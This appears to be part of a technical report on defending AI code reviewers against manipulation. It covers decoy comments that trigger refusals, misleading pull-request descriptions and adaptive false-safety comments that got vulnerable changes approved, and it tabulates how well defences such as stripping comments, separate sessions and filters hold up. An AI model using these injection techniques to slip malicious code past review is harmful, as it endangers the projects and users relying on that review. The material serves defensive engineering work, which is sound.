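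A sandbox is an isolated machine that runs the code and records what it does, such as which files it opens and which servers it contacts. It can catch malware that no rule describes. But it has to build and run each change, which takes time, and it records only what happens during that run. Malware that checks for analysis tools, as UAC-0099's does, may do nothing harmful until it runs outside the sandbox. Cohen recommends a sandbox as one place to send refused files but gives no detection rate.

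### Treating a refusal as a warning

Cohen also recommends treating text written to manipulate an analyser as evidence against the file, whatever verdict the model returns. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis*, an essay about the Hades packages, proposes a fuller procedure. After a refusal, the program logs the file, the cause and the position of the text. It then sends the file to static analysis and a sandbox without using a second model, and urgently alerts a person if either finds something odd.

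Neither source tested this design. It should work well in a project where honest changes almost never cause refusals, and badly in one that develops security tools, where the team would see so many warnings that it would soon learn to ignore them. Logging the position of the text that caused a refusal is also harder than the essay implies, because the stop reason doesn't include a line number. The program would have to split the file and resubmit the pieces to find the text.

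A completed review can contain a similar warning, as when Claude Opus 4.7 called some of the SEVRA-BENCH submissions deceptive. A review format with room only for a verdict and a list of defects would probably lose that warning, so a field for suspected manipulation is worth adding. The field will produce some false alarms, because many projects keep instruction files for coding agents, and those instructions can look like attempts to manipulate the reviewer.

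### Separate contexts

A guardrail evaluates the whole input at once, so one comment can stop all the files in the prompt from being reviewed. Cohen points out that this can happen wherever the comment appears in the file. If each file goes to the model in its own session, a refusal affects only that file.

Splitting a change across separate sessions can hide a flaw that depends on two files, because each file may look harmless alone. Every session also needs its own copy of the background instructions. A team can reduce both problems by reviewing the whole change first and splitting it only after a refusal. If the program halves the set of files after each refusal, it can find a single triggering file among 40 in at most 12 extra calls. It should stop after a fixed number of refusals, since OpenAI may suspend an account whose traffic repeatedly looks suspicious.

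No measurement here shows how many refused reviews this would recover. The closest evidence is PRWeaver's finding that reviewers catch more attacks when they read pull requests separately.

### Retrying with another model

A model from another provider may read a file that the first one refused, as several did with JFrog's sample. But the substitute may be a worse reviewer, and an attacker can deliberately trigger the switch. One compromise for sensitive code is to accept the substitute's findings but not its approval. Any defect it reports would block the change, but if it reports none, the review would still count as incomplete.

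A second review product may skip the same files as the first. In Evron's test, four of the six programs skipped the vulnerable file because of the same kind of rule about file names, and none of the four would have sent it to any model.

A program should retry only reviews that ended without a verdict, because rerunning a rejection gives a bad change another chance to pass. *When AI Agrees Too Much*, the revised version of *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), reports ten reruns of each review in which Claude Code or CodeRabbit had rejected a change that restored a known vulnerability. Claude Code approved 4% of the time and CodeRabbit 8%.

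Rerunning a review that ended in approval can catch passes that happened by chance. When the researchers generated fresh pull requests without using the reviewer's feedback, the reviewer approved 16 of 170. The researchers reran the review five times on each of the 16, and none passed every time. Requiring several reviews to all approve would have stopped these 16, but it would have cost several times as much. It wouldn't stop a mistake that the model makes consistently.

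### Removing comments and descriptions

According to *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, the reviewers CodeRabbit, Copilot and Qodo PR-Agent all put the contributor's description in the prompt without separating it from the code. The simplest defence is to leave the description out of the prompt.

#### The bias study

Mitropoulos and colleagues submitted code changes that restored known vulnerabilities, and described the changes as improvements. They tested Copilot as an interactive assistant answering a person's questions in a chat, and Claude Code as an autonomous reviewer set up as it is in ten real projects.

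Copilot approved or gave unclear advice on 12 of 34 changes. Explicitly instructing it to ignore the description and commit message restored detection in all 12. Claude Code approved 16 of 17 changes, counting those where the attacker could revise the description after a rejection. Removing the description restored detection in 11 of the 16, and adding an explicit instruction raised this to 15 (94%). Claude Code approved the remaining change even when it came with no misleading text, perhaps because the flaw affects only unusual configurations.

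Claude Code still referred to the commit message in some reviews after being told to ignore it. In the revised study, the researchers therefore removed the text itself, one part at a time. They also added CodeRabbit.

| Text removed | Bad changes Claude Code accepted (of 17) | Bad changes CodeRabbit accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
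| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |
| No misleading text in the first place | 1 | 3 |

CodeRabbit still accepted 11 bad changes when only the description was removed, so a team that hides only the description may gain little. Removing all three parts completely undid the effect of the misleading text, but it can't fix mistakes the reviewer makes from the code alone. CodeRabbit still accepted three bad changes that way.

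The attackers had written their text for reviewers without this defence. An attacker who knew about it could move the claims elsewhere, such as into function names, which the researchers suggest disguising as well. These figures also don't show what happens to honest pull requests. If reassuring text makes a model less willing to flag any code, good or bad, removing it will probably cause more wrong rejections.

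#### The adaptive-comment study

In *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), an automated attacker added false safety claims to code comments and revised them in response to the detector's explanations. The code contained 125 flaws, all cases of a C or C++ program using a pointer that may be null. The attack was tested on two small specialised models, OpenVul and VulnLLM-R, and on Vul-RAG and VulTrial, which are built on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

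This table gives the share of detected flaws that the attacker then got past each detector.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Same instruction, and judge the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Separate code-only review first | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
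| Filter out unverifiable comments | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Instructions to distrust comments helped Vul-RAG but made almost no difference to the other three. The models often repeated the instruction and then accepted the comment anyway. Thornton got a better result from similar wording, but with stronger models and comments that didn't adapt. Adaptation matters a great deal, since a single fixed comment got only 3–17% of flaws past Wu and Nita-Rotaru's undefended detectors. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including, but a team shouldn't count on it against a persistent attacker.

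In isolation, one call reviews the code without comments, and a second call receives both that analysis and the comments. This stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R but almost none on VulTrial, where several agents debate each finding and the later agents abandoned the code-only result. A pipeline can avoid this by sending the code-only findings directly to the gate, so that later steps can add findings but not delete them. Wu and Nita-Rotaru didn't test that arrangement. It would also keep false alarms that a comment might have cleared up.

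The filter is a separate model that removes any comment it can't verify from the visible code. Its figures look by far the best, but its test was easier because the attacker's final comments went through the filter once, with no chance to adapt to it. As Wu and Nita-Rotaru acknowledge, other research has found that defences that rely on a model can weaken badly once attackers optimise against them. The filter also adds a model call that can refuse or fail, and the gate has to record those outcomes too.

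#### What the reviewer loses

Comments and descriptions are often true, and a reviewer needs them to judge whether a change does what its author intended. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected removing all comments because earlier research found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. Thornton also reports, on thin evidence, that removal hurt weaker models. IT Brief Australia lists comment removal among the defences suggested by the results of Cloudflare's study of malicious scripts. It also lists putting working code ahead of library code in large files, disguising variable names and asking narrower questions, though a narrow question about one kind of abuse may miss another.

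A team can still make use of the accompanying text by running two reviews. The first checks the code for security flaws without using the text. The second uses both the code and the text to check the change against its stated purpose. Either review can block the merge. Running both roughly doubles the cost, which may be acceptable for login code but wasteful for a documentation site.

Removing comments safely also requires a parser for each language. A simple text search can mistake part of a string for a comment and delete working code, and then the model reviews a different program from the one the project merges.

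Removing comments might also prevent some refusals. The essay on Hades recommends sending code and comments to separate checks, which would have kept the decoy out of the code review. This would have helped less with the fingerprinting script that veritas found, because some of its alarming words were function names.

### Access programmes for verified defenders

Providers offer looser limits to people who can show they do defensive security work. In June 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gave verified users a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let defenders apply for exemptions from its default blocks, according to the essay on Hades.

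Both companies have since released newer models. Cybersecurity organisations have been able to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 since 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is generally available but has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Even with OpenAI's access level for approved defenders, a model can still refuse, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the August comparison.

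The essay's objection is that these programmes verify the user, while the text that triggers the guardrail comes from somebody else. A bank's security team can prove its identity and still get a refusal because a stranger put a comment in a file. The approved access also may not cover the subject of that text. The Hades and GuardBreaker decoys are about weapons, so they could still trigger a guardrail even if the limits on security work are looser.

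Access to a model with fewer limits should help more with honest changes, such as a test that reproduces the attack a fix prevents. I expect that to be its main value for a code reviewer, but these sources don't measure it. Such a model may also be more willing to follow a harmful instruction planted in a diff, so a team that uses one should not let it run commands or merge changes.

### Testing the pipeline with known failures

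A team can test most of this without hostile text by replacing the model with a small program that simulates each kind of failure in turn: an empty refusal, a refusal after partial text, a truncated answer, an unreadable answer, a timeout, and an ordinary sentence declining the task. The gate should report INCOMPLETE every time. These tests take seconds and make no model calls, so they can run whenever someone changes the reviewer.

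Simulated answers also avoid a risk of using Anthropic's old test string, which could make the real reviewer refuse if it was stored in the repository.

Evron describes a second kind of test for detecting files that never reach the model. A team takes code with a known vulnerability and changes something that doesn't affect how it runs, such as a file's name or folder, a function's name or a comment. The reviewer should still report the vulnerability. The test needs only the original and changed versions, not a labelled dataset, and the steps that select files can run without a model.

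Some evidence supports the method. Evron used changes of this kind to show how findings disappear, reported the faults to the maintainers of all 12 programs, and writes that many had been fixed before publication. Evron didn't measure how often the faults occur in real repositories.

Simulated failures can't show how the current model and guardrail behave, so a team also needs some live tests. It can keep changes that previously caused refusals or false approvals in a separate, restricted repository and resubmit them on a schedule, since guardrails change. Live tests cost money, and those that use OpenAI should run from a separate account so they don't put the real reviewer's access at risk.

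At least one test should confirm that GitHub refuses to merge a pull request when its review fails, because a gate script can return the right result and still have no effect if its check isn't marked as required. The team can test this by opening a harmless pull request in a test repository with the same branch rules and forcing the review to fail.
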